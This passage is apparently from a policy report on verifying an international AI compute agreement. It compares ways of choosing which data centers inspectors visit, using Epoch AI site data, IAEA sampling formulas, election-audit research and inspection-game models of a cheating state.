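A site's planned size can be far from its current size. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three largest sites in early November were Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle with 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin ranked first by planned capacity, with 2,263 MW, and Abilene was not in the top five. Sites can also grow more slowly than planned. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to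 Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which drew on Epoch's data, projected that Meta's Prometheus site would grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. In late November, Epoch put it at 676 MW, well short of the forecast even if the forecast included cooling and the estimate did not.

In the ten-site example, suppose the state declares D at its planned 200,000 accelerators when only 100,000 are there. D's chance of selection rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and A's falls from 0.8 to 0.73. The inspectorate would then spend more of its effort on a site that is still under construction.

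A building can also have power before its chips are running. Epoch counts a second building at Core42's site at Lake Mariner, New York, as operational from 31 March 2026, which raised the site's capacity from 16 to 58 MW. But a drone video on 8 May showed that the cooling fans weren't moving, which suggests that the building was not in use. A state therefore has to specify in its declaration whether "operational" means that the building has power, that the chips are installed, or that they are running. For detecting missing chips, the installation date matters, because the state could move the chips from then on.

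Many sites do work other than AI. In September 2025, the company that runs Lake Mariner reported 245 MW for Bitcoin mining and 22.5 MW for high-performance computing, so the power supplied to the whole site would have been about twelve times the power for high-performance computing. SpaceXAI rents only part of a building in Atlanta that it shares with other tenants, so the building's cooling equipment is a poor guide to the size of its cluster. A count of accelerators avoids this problem. A power figure would need either separate metering for the AI halls or a rule that the whole site's power is counted.

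Lake Mariner also appears in Epoch's data as two data centers, one for Core42 and one for Anthropic. Epoch groups buildings that are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or operator, while Pilz and colleagues require a contiguous campus. Two honest states could follow different conventions, and under equal-chance selection the state that listed one campus as two sites would double its chance of a visit. Under proportional selection, the two halves' probabilities would add up to what the whole campus would have had, as long as that probability is below one, but the visit would cover only one half.

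The last source of error is growth between the declaration and the draw. With updates only every 90 days, as MIRI's proposal allows, a register that was correct on 6 April 2026 would have shown Colossus 2 at about half its real size for the three weeks before the next update. The largest sites are the most exposed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If D doubled in size after the register closed, its chance of selection would stay at 0.2, while an up-to-date list would give it 0.36. The simplest remedy is to have every state report on the same day, shortly before each draw, what it has installed.

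### How uneven real sites are

Proportional selection would have no advantage over an equal-chance draw if all sites were the same size. The gain in detection depends on how much site sizes vary, as measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is zero when all sites are equal. In the ten-site example, the mean is 100,000 accelerators and the standard deviation is about 113,000, so the coefficient is about 1.13.

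Epoch's list from late November 2026 covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of 159 MW per site. The five largest are Colossus 2 (1,246 MW), New Carlisle (1,037), Abilene (824), Prometheus (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636). Together they have 28 percent of the power. If an inspectorate could make 20 visits and chose sites with probability proportional to power, the three largest would be selected with certainty.

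Epoch does not give a coefficient of variation, but its figures put it between 1.10, if the other 94 sites were all the same size, and about 1.9, if their sizes varied as much as possible with none above 636 MW.

Sizes published between September and late November for 21 of these other sites narrow this down. They are 473, 237, 210, 197, 170, 169, 129, 118, 118, 87, 80, 75, 72, 65, 58, 50, 47, 42, 41, 28 and 17 MW. Their mean is 118 MW, close to the 120 MW mean of all 94, and their coefficient of variation is 0.85. If the remaining 73 sites are similarly spread, the coefficient for the whole list is about 1.3. This figure is calculated from Epoch's estimates, which have errors of their own, and it would change with the measure of size. Abilene, for instance, has a fifth less power capacity than New Carlisle but more computing power (1,019,000 against 818,000 H100e).

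Other data also show a few very large sites and many small ones. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from the investment firm Air Street, counts 460,904 deployed GPUs of the H100's generation, of which 200,000 are at one site, Colossus 1. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. The number of GPUs was not public for most of them, so the paper uses investment as a proxy for size. U.S. companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment. By this measure, the average U.S.-run project is about four times as large as the average of the rest. The dataset mixes existing and planned projects, and some governments deliberately underreport theirs.

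In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, the number of chips in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025, their power needs by 2.0 and their performance by 2.5. At these rates, a leading site built two years after another would have about 2.6 times as many chips, 4 times the power and 6 times the performance. Drawing by performance therefore concentrates visits on the newest sites more than drawing by chip count does. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it excludes systems with less than 1 percent of the leader's performance.

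Epoch's list also leaves out most small sites, because it mainly covers sites that will reach about 100 MW when complete. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that the list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s corresponds to roughly 0.02 MW, so a real register would contain many more small sites. Adding 900 sites of 1 MW each to Epoch's 99 would increase total power by only 6 percent but would raise the coefficient of variation from about 1.3 to about 4.8. The variation in site size on a real register would therefore depend heavily on the smallest site that the agreement requires states to declare.

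## How much detection improves over an equal-chance draw

Proportional selection can more than double the chance of finding a violation compared with an equal-chance draw. The gain depends on where the violation is likely to be and how much more it costs to visit a large site than a small one. This comparison assumes that declared sizes are accurate and that the state does not plan its violation around the draw. Figures without a named source were calculated for this report.

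### A violation on a random chip

Suppose a violation is equally likely to involve any declared chip. The chance that it is at a particular site then equals that site's share of all declared chips, x/X. Suppose also that inspectors always find the violation if they visit the site where it occurred.

With equal-chance selection, each of the N declared sites has a probability of n/N, so the detection probability is n/N wherever the violation is. With proportional selection, the violation is at a site with probability x/X, and inspectors visit that site with probability n·x/X. Multiplying the two and adding up over all sites gives:

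detection probability = n × Σx² / X²

In the ten-site example, the squares of the sites' shares add up to 0.2275, of which site A contributes 0.16. Two visits therefore find the violation with probability 0.455, compared with 0.20 for equal-chance selection.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives N × Σx² / X², which is the mean of the squared sizes divided by the square of the mean size. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so this ratio equals 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation. In the example, CV² is 1.275, so proportional selection makes detection 2.275 times as likely as an equal-chance draw does.

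The formula overstates the gain once there are certainty sites. With three visits, site A is a certainty site, and the detection probability is 0.625 rather than the 0.68 the formula gives, compared with 0.30 for equal-chance selection. With five visits, the probability is 0.81, compared with 0.50 for equal-chance selection. With ten visits, both methods cover every site, so there is no gain.

The gain also disappears if the violation is equally likely to be at any site. Proportional selection then finds it with probability 0.20, the same as equal-chance selection, because the extra chance at A and B offsets the lower chance at the small sites. Equal likelihood may be the better assumption for misuse, since even the smallest sites could finish a training run at MIRI's limit.

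If the state ignored the draw, the inspectorate could do even better by visiting A and B every time, which would find a violation on a random chip with probability 0.60. The inspectorate draws at random because a state would soon notice this pattern and use another site.

### The gain on real lists of sites

For the 99 sites on Epoch's list from late November 2026, the estimated coefficient of variation is about 1.27, which gives a gain of about 2.6. If power is a fair guide to the number of chips, ten visits selected by size would find a violation on a random chip about 26 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for equal-chance selection. With 20 visits, three sites are certain to be selected, and the chances are 47 and 20 percent.

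The gain is smaller on a list that Epoch AI published earlier in the year, which gives each site's computing power by date. The 39 sites running on 11 June 2026 averaged about 198,000 H100e, with a coefficient of variation of 0.89, which gives a gain of 1.8. Ten visits would find a violation 46 percent of the time under proportional selection and 26 percent under equal-chance selection. The largest site in June had just under four times the average computing power, compared with nearly eight times the average power capacity for the largest site in November.

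Adding small sites to the register would make the gain from proportional selection much larger, but only because equal-chance selection would do worse. With 900 sites of 1 MW each added to the November list, the factor rises from 2.6 to about 24. With ten visits, the detection probability of proportional selection falls from 26 to 24 percent, while that of equal-chance selection falls from 10 to 1 percent because nine out of ten of its visits now go to sites with almost no chips. An inspectorate could bring equal-chance selection back to nearly 10 percent by leaving the 900 small sites out of the draw, but it would then never visit them.

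### Emptied sites

A state that needs chips for a secret data center might empty one or more declared sites completely. Suppose the emptied sites held a share f of all declared chips. If the inspectorate draws in proportion to size with replacement, each draw picks an emptied site with probability f. All n draws miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the formula, the probability of detection depends only on the total share of chips missing, not on which sites the state emptied. Emptying site A removes 40 percent of the chips, and two draws detect this with probability 0.64. Emptying either site C or the four 25,000-chip sites removes 10 percent, and two draws detect this with probability 0.19.

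Equal-chance selection finds the emptied site A with probability only 0.20. But it finds at least one of the four emptied small sites with probability 0.67, because two visits among ten sites miss all four only a third of the time. The chance of detection depends on the number of missing chips under proportional selection and on the number of empty sites under equal-chance selection. If the harm comes from the chips, it is more useful for detection to depend on chips, even though proportional selection does worse when the four small sites are emptied.

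The systematic draw, which never picks the same site twice in the example, does a little better than drawing with replacement. It finds the emptied site A with probability 0.80 and the four small sites with probability 0.195. The shuffle matters here too, because if the list always ran from largest to smallest, any of the four smallest sites could be drawn only together with B. A state that emptied B and those four would have removed 30 percent of its chips. Two draws with replacement would find this with probability 0.51, compared with 0.40 for the unshuffled systematic draw.

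In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest derive the same formula for checking electronic vote counts against paper ballots. An auditor draws precincts (local voting districts) in proportion to how many votes a cheat could have shifted in each one. The auditor's chance of finding the fraud then depends only on the total number of votes shifted, however the cheat spreads them across precincts.

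Aslam and colleagues also show how ignoring size weakens an audit. In a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, the 640 precincts ranged from 132 to 1,637 votes. They suppose that the winning margin was 1 percent and that a cheat would risk changing at most 20 percent of the votes in any precinct. If all the precincts had been the same size, the cheat would have had to alter 16 of them, and an equal-chance sample of 93 would have caught the fraud about 92 percent of the time. But altering the seven largest precincts was enough to change the result, and the same sample would catch that only 67 percent of the time. To get back to 92 percent, the auditor would have to check 193 precincts with equal chances, or about 93 with a rule that favors larger precincts.

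### A few chips from every site

A state could instead take a small share of the chips from each site. This is easier to detect, because every site inspectors visit then has missing chips. If 10 percent of the chips are missing at every site and inspectors check 50 chips at one site, they find at least one missing with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995.

The table below compares five ways of removing 100,000 chips in the ten-site example, with two visits and 50 chips checked at each.

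| Chips removed | Equal-chance | Proportional, with replacement | Proportional, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| All of G, H, I and J | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Half of B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| A quarter of A | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| A tenth of every site | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

When the inspectorate draws with replacement, the state can do no better than to empty whole sites. If a share g of a site's chips is missing, m checks find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − g)ᵐ, which is never less than g. Each draw therefore finds a missing chip with probability at least f, and n draws find one with probability at least 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, however the state spreads the removals.

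This counts a single missing chip as detection. But staff lose track of chips or record the wrong serial number. If 0.5 percent of the register's entries were honest mistakes, 22 percent of visits with 50 checks would turn up at least one mistake. An inspectorate might therefore raise an alarm only after finding two or more missing chips. At a site with 10 percent of its chips missing, 50 checks would still find at least two with probability 0.966.

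### What a visit costs

The comparison so far counts a visit to a large site the same as a visit to a small one. If inspectors had to check every chip at each site they visited, the cost of a visit would rise with the number of chips, and proportional selection would lose its advantage.

If a violation is on a random chip and inspectors check every chip at the sites they visit, the detection probability equals the average share of chips they check, whatever rule picks the sites. In the ten-site example, two proportional visits cover 455,000 chips on average and two equal-chance visits cover 200,000, so the detection probabilities are 0.455 and 0.20. An inspectorate with enough staff to check 455,000 chips could also reach 0.455 with equal-chance selection by making an average of 4.55 visits per round.

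Real costs would probably fall somewhere in between. Flights, visas and negotiations over access cost about the same for any site, while some of the work grows with the site. Let k be the part of the cost that grows with size, divided by the fixed part, at a site of average size. For a given budget, proportional selection then multiplies detection by:

(1 + CV²)(1 + k) / (1 + k(1 + CV²))

When k is zero, the gain is the full 1 + CV². In the ten-site example, the gain is 2.04 if the size-related part is a tenth of the fixed part, 1.39 if the two are equal, and 1.05 if the size-related part is ten times as large. Searches for hidden chips are likely to have a high k, because inspectors need access to every room and large sites have more rooms.

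For missing chips, inspectors can keep k low by checking the same number of chips at every site. Shavit expects that sending an inspector to a data center may be cost-effective when it holds several of the sampled chips, since one trip then covers them all. But a sample does not always find the violation. Suppose all the missing chips come from one site, that the chance of it being a given site is proportional to size, and that inspectors check 300 chips per visit:

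| Chips missing at the site | Equal-chance | Proportional | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.151 | 0.284 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.455 | 2.3 |

Proportional selection gives no gain when one chip is missing, because 300 checks cover a smaller share of a larger site. When 10,000 are missing, 300 checks are almost certain to find one even at A, so the whole gain remains. Proportional selection therefore helps most when a violation involves enough chips to show up in a modest sample from a very large site. A training run that uses most of a site's chips would meet this condition if the chips kept reliable logs.

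Research on election audits suggests a limit to the cost argument. Aslam and colleagues measure cost by the number of votes recounted, so large precincts cost more, and they treat the fixed cost of each precinct as small. They still find that favoring large precincts can cut the cost by a factor of two or three, because they assume a cheater concentrates fraud in the largest precincts rather than picking votes at random. A state that emptied site A would likewise concentrate its cheating at the largest site. If inspectors checked every chip at the sites they visited, two visits chosen in proportion to size would find A empty with probability 0.80, compared with 0.455 for equal-chance selection on the same budget.

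### How the IAEA samples items of unequal mass

A plant that makes reactor fuel holds thousands of containers of uranium, some much heavier than others, and nuclear inspectors have long had to choose which ones to check. The plant's declaration lists each container, much as a register would list chips or sites.

In the statistical volume of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) has inspectors sort the items into groups called strata and calculate a sample for each:

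items to check = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

Here N is the number of items in the stratum and x is the average mass of material in each. M is the goal amount, the quantity whose loss inspectors want to detect, and β is the acceptable probability of missing that loss. The formula assumes that a plant diverting material would empty as few items as possible, because each falsified item gives inspectors another chance to detect the diversion.

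In the manual's example, one stratum of a plant has 12,000 items of 20 kg each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items to take that much, and inspectors would need to check 470 items to have a 95 percent chance (β = 5 percent) of finding at least one emptied item. Another stratum has 47,760 items of 5 kg each, and inspectors would check 475 of them. The two strata hold nearly the same mass and get nearly the same number of checks, so a 20 kg item is about four times as likely to be checked as a 5 kg item.

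This has the same advantage as drawing sites in proportion to size. The manual considers several ways a diverter could take the 1,500 kg from seven strata. In one, the diverter takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the rest from three others. Inspectors would have about a 30 percent chance of missing the loss in each of the two largest strata, but only a 4.4 percent chance of missing it in every stratum. The manual also treats the problem as a game between inspector and diverter and gets almost the same sample sizes, 479 and 477 items for the two largest strata.

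One of the methods of Aslam and colleagues uses the IAEA's formula in another form. The chance of auditing a precinct is 1 − r^(f/m), where r is the accepted risk of missing the fraud, f is the precinct's possible fraud, and m is the amount of fraud that would change the result. Applied to the ten sites, with a 5 percent risk of missing the loss of 100,000 chips from emptied sites, the rule gives A and B a probability of almost one, C and D 0.95 each, E and F 0.78 each, and the four smallest sites 0.53 each. This takes about 7.6 visits per round on average, compared with 9.5 if every site had the same probability. With so few sites, both rules require visiting most of them to keep the risk that low.

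The IAEA manual also covers the case where items in some strata cost more to check. Once the goal amount and the detection probability are fixed, these cost differences do not change the sample sizes, because a diverter could take everything from an expensive stratum that inspectors had neglected, and extra checks in a cheaper one would not make up for that. Cost therefore matters less to an inspectorate that wants a guaranteed minimum chance of finding a given loss wherever it occurs than to one that wants the highest average detection probability for its money.

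The manual treats small removals separately. Inspectors can often spot an empty container by tipping it, but this quick test might miss one that has lost only a fifth of its contents. A diverter who took 4 kg from each 20 kg item would have to take from 375 items to reach 1,500 kg, so 96 accurate measurements would be enough, compared with 470 quick tests for emptied items. As with chips, removals spread over many items take fewer checks to find, but each check has to be more precise. A later paper, *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), tested the assumption that a diverter takes the same amount from every affected item, and its results suggest "significant complexity" in how well inspectors' measurements detect partial removals.

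An inspector checking containers in a fuel plant is already on site, and a 20 kg container takes about as much work to check as a 5 kg one. This is the low-k case, in which sampling by size helps most. A data center is more like a whole plant than a container, so the comparison holds only if inspectors keep the work per visit roughly constant.

The IAEA's formula treats all items within a stratum as equally heavy. Jaech and Donoho, two IAEA staff members, write in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989) that this assumption is "generally invalid to some extent" and work out larger or smaller samples for uneven strata. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (2017), Norman, Krieger and Burr model each item's mass as varying at random. They calculate how this variation affects the number of items inspectors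 need to check and their chance of catching a diverter who empties as few items as possible.

Assuming that sites are the same size can greatly overstate the chance of detection when they differ as much as data centers do. Suppose an inspectorate put the ten sites in one stratum, assumed that each had the average of 100,000 chips, and planned to detect the loss of 400,000. It would expect the state to empty four sites, and two equal-chance visits would find at least one of them with probability 0.67. But the state could get all 400,000 by emptying site A alone, which the two visits would find with probability 0.20.

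## When the violator chooses the site

A government that plans to break an agreement would choose the location deliberately. The agreement would probably state the selection rule, so the government could calculate each site's selection probability from its own declaration, but it would not know which sites the next draw will pick. The calculations below assume that the government declares every size truthfully and, unless otherwise stated, that inspectors find any violation at a site they visit.

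Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee keeps to a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The model assumes the inspectee plans any violation strategically. Early work, from about 1961 to 1968, concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Later work dealt with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then with agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

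Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) give a small example in *Inspection and crime prevention*. An individual gets 2 for violating without being inspected, −1 for being caught, and 0 for complying. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −2 for missing one, and −1 for inspecting someone who complied. If the inspector always came, the individual would comply, and the inspector would then prefer to stay away, which would make violating worthwhile again. With these payoffs, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with the inspector coming two times out of three and the individual violating one time in four.

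*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector who announces the procedure in advance, as would happen under an agreement with a published selection rule. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the inspectorate loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, as long as it keeps the result of the draw secret.

### A violation that fits any site

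Suppose the state needs so few chips that any of the ten sites would do. Under proportional selection, it would compare the selection probabilities and use one of the four 25,000-chip sites, where inspectors making two visits would find the violation with probability 0.05. Under equal-chance selection, they would find it with probability 0.20 at any site. No rule can guarantee more than 0.20, because the ten probabilities add up to two, so at least one site always has 0.20 or less and the state would use that site.

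This is a realistic case for an agreement with a limit as low as MIRI's, which even the smallest sites could quickly reach.

Proportional selection does better when the violation is a small theft of chips, because inspectors check only a sample at each site. Suppose they check 300 chips per visit and the state takes 100 chips from one site. Under equal-chance selection, the state would take them from A, where 300 checks would probably miss them, and inspectors would detect the theft with probability 0.014. Under proportional selection, its best choice would be one of the smallest sites, with a detection probability of 0.035. For a theft of 1,000 chips, equal-chance selection does better, with a detection probability of 0.106 compared with 0.05 under proportional selection.

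Some violations need a minimum number of chips at one site. The state would then use the smallest site that is large enough:

| Chips needed at one site | Smallest suitable site | Equal-chance | Proportional | Equal-chance among suitable sites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | G | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | E | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 200,000 | B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
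| 400,000 | A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Proportional selection beats an equal-chance draw only if the violation needs a site larger than the average, which is 100,000 chips here. An inspectorate that knew the minimum size needed could do better than either by leaving out the sites that are too small and drawing among the others with equal chance. But if it assumed a minimum of 100,000 chips when 50,000 were enough, a violator could use E or F with no chance of being inspected.

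### A gain that grows with the site

Now suppose that the state gains more by misusing more chips, and that a visit exposes the misuse however many chips are involved. The state might as well misuse the whole site. *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband* (Hohzaki, 2011) models a similar choice. Customs has a limited number of patrols, and a smuggler decides each day how much to ship. When the chance of capture does not depend on the amount, the smuggler's best plan is to ship either everything or nothing each day.

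Let the state's gain be the number of chips at the site, x, if inspectors don't come, and zero if they do. Under proportional selection, its expected gain is:

x × (1 − n·x/X)

The state's expected gain rises with x at first, because a larger site has more chips, and then falls, because inspectors are more likely to visit. It peaks at x = X/(2n), where the selection probability is one half. In the ten-site example, the peak is at 250,000 chips. The curve is symmetrical around its peak, so the state's best choice is the site closest to that size, which is B. Inspectors visit B with probability 0.4, so the state's expected gain is 0.6 × 200,000, or 120,000 chips.

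The next table gives the expected gain at each site, in thousands of chips, under four rules. The last two columns are explained below.

| Site | Equal-chance | Proportional | Square-root | Game-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400) | **320** | 80 | **219** | **73** |
| B (200) | 160 | **120** | 136 | **73** |
| C, D (100) | 80 | 80 | 77 | **73** |
| E, F (50) | 40 | 45 | 42 | 50 |
| G to J (25) | 20 | 24 | 22 | 25 |

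The bold figure in each column is the state's largest expected gain. Under equal-chance selection, the state would use A and expect to gain 320,000 chips, nearly three times as much as under proportional selection. Proportional selection also caps the expected gain at X/(4n), or 125,000 chips here, whatever the sizes of the sites. Equal-chance selection has no such cap, because the gain grows with the size of the largest site.

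The same thing happens with real sites. If one state owned all 99 sites on Epoch's list and inspectors made ten visits, X/(2n) would be 785 MW. Under proportional selection, the state's best site for a violation would be Abilene, at 824 MW, with an expected gain of about 390 MW. Under equal-chance selection, it would be Colossus 2, with an expected gain of about 1,120 MW.

### The rule that leaves the state the least

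The inspectorate can do better than proportional selection in this game. Proportional selection makes A unattractive to the state but leaves B vulnerable. Moving some of the probability to B would lower the state's best expected gain.

To find the best rule, fix a target v and ask how many visits it takes to hold the state's expected gain to v at every site. A site with v chips or fewer needs no visits, because even an undetected violation there gains no more than v. A larger site needs a selection probability p for which x(1 − p) is at most v, so the smallest sufficient probability is:

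p = 1 − v/x

The inspectorate then lowers v until these probabilities add up to the number of visits it has. In the ten-site example, four sites have more than v chips. Their probabilities add up to 4 − v × (1/400 + 1/200 + 1/100 + 1/100), with v in thousands. Setting this sum equal to 2, the number of visits, gives v of about 73. The selection probability is then 0.82 for A, 0.64 for B, 0.27 each for C and D, and zero for the other six sites.

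No other rule with two visits does better, because lowering v would require a higher inspection probability at all four sites, and both visits are already allocated. The state expects 73,000 chips from any of the four, so it has no reason to prefer one. But if it always used the same site, the inspectorate would learn to go there. The state's best plan is to choose at random, with probability inversely proportional to size: A about 9 percent of the time, B 18 percent, and C and D 36 percent each. A strategic violator is therefore most likely to use one of the medium-sized sites, while a violation on a randomly chosen chip is most likely to be at A.

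The weakness of this rule is that inspectors never visit E, F, G, H, I or J. This is sensible for a single violation at one site, because the state gains at most 50,000 chips at any of them, less than the 73,000 it can expect elsewhere. With more visits, the small sites would enter the draw, E and F at about 2.6 visits per round and the four smallest at about 4.3.

A state could also use several sites at once. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, Lippitz and Strait (1989) expected a violator to spread weapons production over a wide area so that satellites would not notice a concentration. If inspectors never visited the six small sites, the state could use all 200,000 chips there at no risk. Adding C could raise its expected gain to about 218,000 chips, even if a visit to C would make it lose the gain from every site.

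Proportional selection holds up better against this. With independent draws, only the share f of all chips involved in the violation matters, as with emptied sites, so the state's expected gain is X × f × (1 − f)². This peaks when f is about a third and never exceeds 148,000 chips in the example. Under equal-chance selection, the state would use A and B together and expect to gain about 373,000. The game-optimal rule is therefore the best of the three only if something, such as the need for fast links between chips, keeps the violation at one site.

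### When being caught is costly

So far we have assumed that a state caught cheating loses only the gain it hoped for. It might also face sanctions, or other states might resume their own AI programs. In an analysis by Lippitz and Strait, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a state complies with a treaty only as long as the expected value of complying exceeds that of evading it. False accusations reduce the value of complying, so inspectors who often accuse innocent states make cheating more attractive.

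Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the inspection probability at which a violator is indifferent. In the terms used here, it is:

p = x / (λ(x + F))

F is the penalty in the same units as the gain, and λ is the chance that a visit finds the violation. If λ is 1 and F equals the gain from 100,000 chips, the probability of a visit must be 0.8 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.2 for G. The probabilities for all ten sites add up to about 3.9, so two visits per round would be too few to deter the state at every site.

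Two visits are enough if the penalty is larger. It would have to be worth about 315,000 chips under the best possible allocation, 475,000 under proportional selection, about 483,000 under square-root selection and 1.6 million under equal-chance selection.

Proportional selection does fairly well because x/(x + F) is almost proportional to x when F is much larger than x. The best rule gets closer to proportional selection as the penalty grows, and no site's probability falls to zero. This is probably the strongest game-theoretic argument for drawing by size, but it depends on states finding the penalty credible and on inspectors detecting violations. If λ were one half, the required probabilities would double, and at a penalty of 315,000 chips A would need a probability of 1.12, which no number of visits could provide.

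### Weighting by the square root of size

The square-root rule gives each site a probability proportional to the square root of its size, so a site with four times as many chips as another gets twice the probability. Some treaty inspection formulas also contain a square root, but for other reasons.

The rule comes from research on airport screening. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asked how often security staff should search people they consider more likely to be dangerous. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, restate the problem with explicit assumptions. Exactly one item on the list is the guilty one, and the inspector knows the probability pᵢ that it is item i. Each draw picks item i with probability qᵢ, independently of earlier draws, and the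 search continues until the inspector finds the guilty item.

If item i is guilty, the search takes 1/qᵢ draws on average. Averaging over all the items gives:

average number of draws = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

Hoogstrate and Klaassen use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that this sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. If qᵢ equals pᵢ, every term is one and the sum is N, the number of items. An equal-chance draw also gives N. By this measure, searching people in proportion to suspicion is no better than searching at random. Press attributes this to repeated searches of innocent people with high probabilities.

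If the violation is on a random chip in the ten-site example, pᵢ is site i's share of all chips. The average search then takes 10 draws (5 rounds of two visits) under both proportional and equal-chance selection, and 7.8 draws (3.9 rounds) under the square-root rule. Proportional selection takes 1.25 rounds on average to find a violation at A but 20 to find one at G. The long searches at small sites like G cancel out its advantage over equal-chance selection at the large ones.

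Hoogstrate and Klaassen also allow for inspectors who sometimes miss the violation. If a visit to site i detects it with probability sᵢ, the best weights are √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so sites where a violation is harder to spot get more visits. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing and inspectors check 300 per visit. They would notice the loss about half the time at A and almost always at G. A's probability should then be about 5.5 times G's instead of four.

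An inspectorate that keeps a record of its visits could be faster than any of these methods by working down the list from the largest site to the smallest, which would take 2.9 visits on average. This works only if the violation stays at one site. A state that knew the order could move its forbidden work to a site that inspectors had just left.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects to averaging the number of checks, because a terrorist who gets onto a plane with a bomb won't come back to be checked again. Meng argues that screeners should minimise the probability of escape instead. In Meng's example, staff can search 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker escapes with probability 75 percent under equal-chance selection, about 34 percent under the square-root rule and 15 percent if staff search the 220 most suspicious passengers. Meng also points out that Press's formula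 can give probabilities above one. In the ten-site example, site A's probability would be 1.13 with five visits, so the inspectorate would have to make A a certainty site.

The right criterion for data centers depends on how long the violation lasts. A secret training run that takes many months gives inspectors several chances to catch it, unlike a bomb. Meng also finds the rule that minimises the chance of escaping L rounds in a row. With one round, inspectors should always visit the likeliest sites, A and B. As L grows, the best rule approaches equal-chance selection. With two rounds, it gives the same probabilities as the game-optimal rule above (0.82, 0.64, 0.27 and 0.27, and zero for the small sites), because both problems require x(1 − p) to be equal at every site inspectors might visit.

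All of these results, including Meng's, assume that the location of the violation is random, with known probabilities. Meng mentions that terrorists might exploit any non-uniform rule, but does not model this. Against a state that chooses its site for the largest expected gain, the square-root rule does worse than proportional selection. Inspectors would visit A with probability only 0.45, so the state would use A, for an expected gain of 219,000 chips. The square-root rule is reasonable if the inspectorate expects violations that are long-lasting and badly planned, such as a company ignoring the rules without its government's knowledge.

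### Spreading or concentrating the effort

Inspectors also have to decide how much effort to spend at each site. In *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) consider an inspector who has a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time to allocate between two countries, and whose inspections can miss violations. The best allocation depends on the shape of the detection function, which relates the effort spent on a country to the chance of catching a violation there. If each extra unit of effort raises that chance by more than the one before (a convex function), the inspector should pick one country at random and spend everything on it. If each extra unit raises it by less (a concave function), the inspector should spread the effort over both countries according to a fixed plan.

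Both shapes occur at data centers. Once inspectors are on site, each further check adds less to the chance of detection, because earlier checks may already have found a missing chip. But getting to the site takes money and staff time without adding any chance of detection.

Suppose two sites have 100,000 chips each and one of them is missing 1,000. If travel were free and inspectors could make 300 checks, splitting the checks evenly would find the loss with probability 0.78, compared with 0.48 for making all 300 at one site chosen at random. If each trip instead costs as much as 200 checks and the budget is worth 500, one trip leaves 300 checks and again gives 0.48, while two trips leave only 50 checks per site and give 0.39. Choosing sites at random therefore makes sense mainly because trips are expensive. If remote checks could replace trips, for example by having every site send in sampled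 chips, the inspectorate should check some chips from all ten sites in every round.

Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that a rule fixing in advance how inspectors distribute their effort can waste much of that effort. A treaty that required proportional selection would fix the distribution this way, as would one that gave each country the same quota of visits. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends their model to many countries with several facilities each, and gives a method for assigning staff to individual facilities when each country acts in its own interest. Such a method needs estimates of what each country would gain by cheating, and countries would hardly accept those estimates as a basis for how often they are inspected. A fixed formula based on size wastes some effort, but governments are more likely to agree on it.

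### How large a violation must be before small sites can be ignored

Lippitz and Strait consider deterrence effective if it prevents "militarily significant" evasion. An inspectorate that never visits its smallest sites would need a similar standard, since it would be accepting any violation small enough to fit in them.

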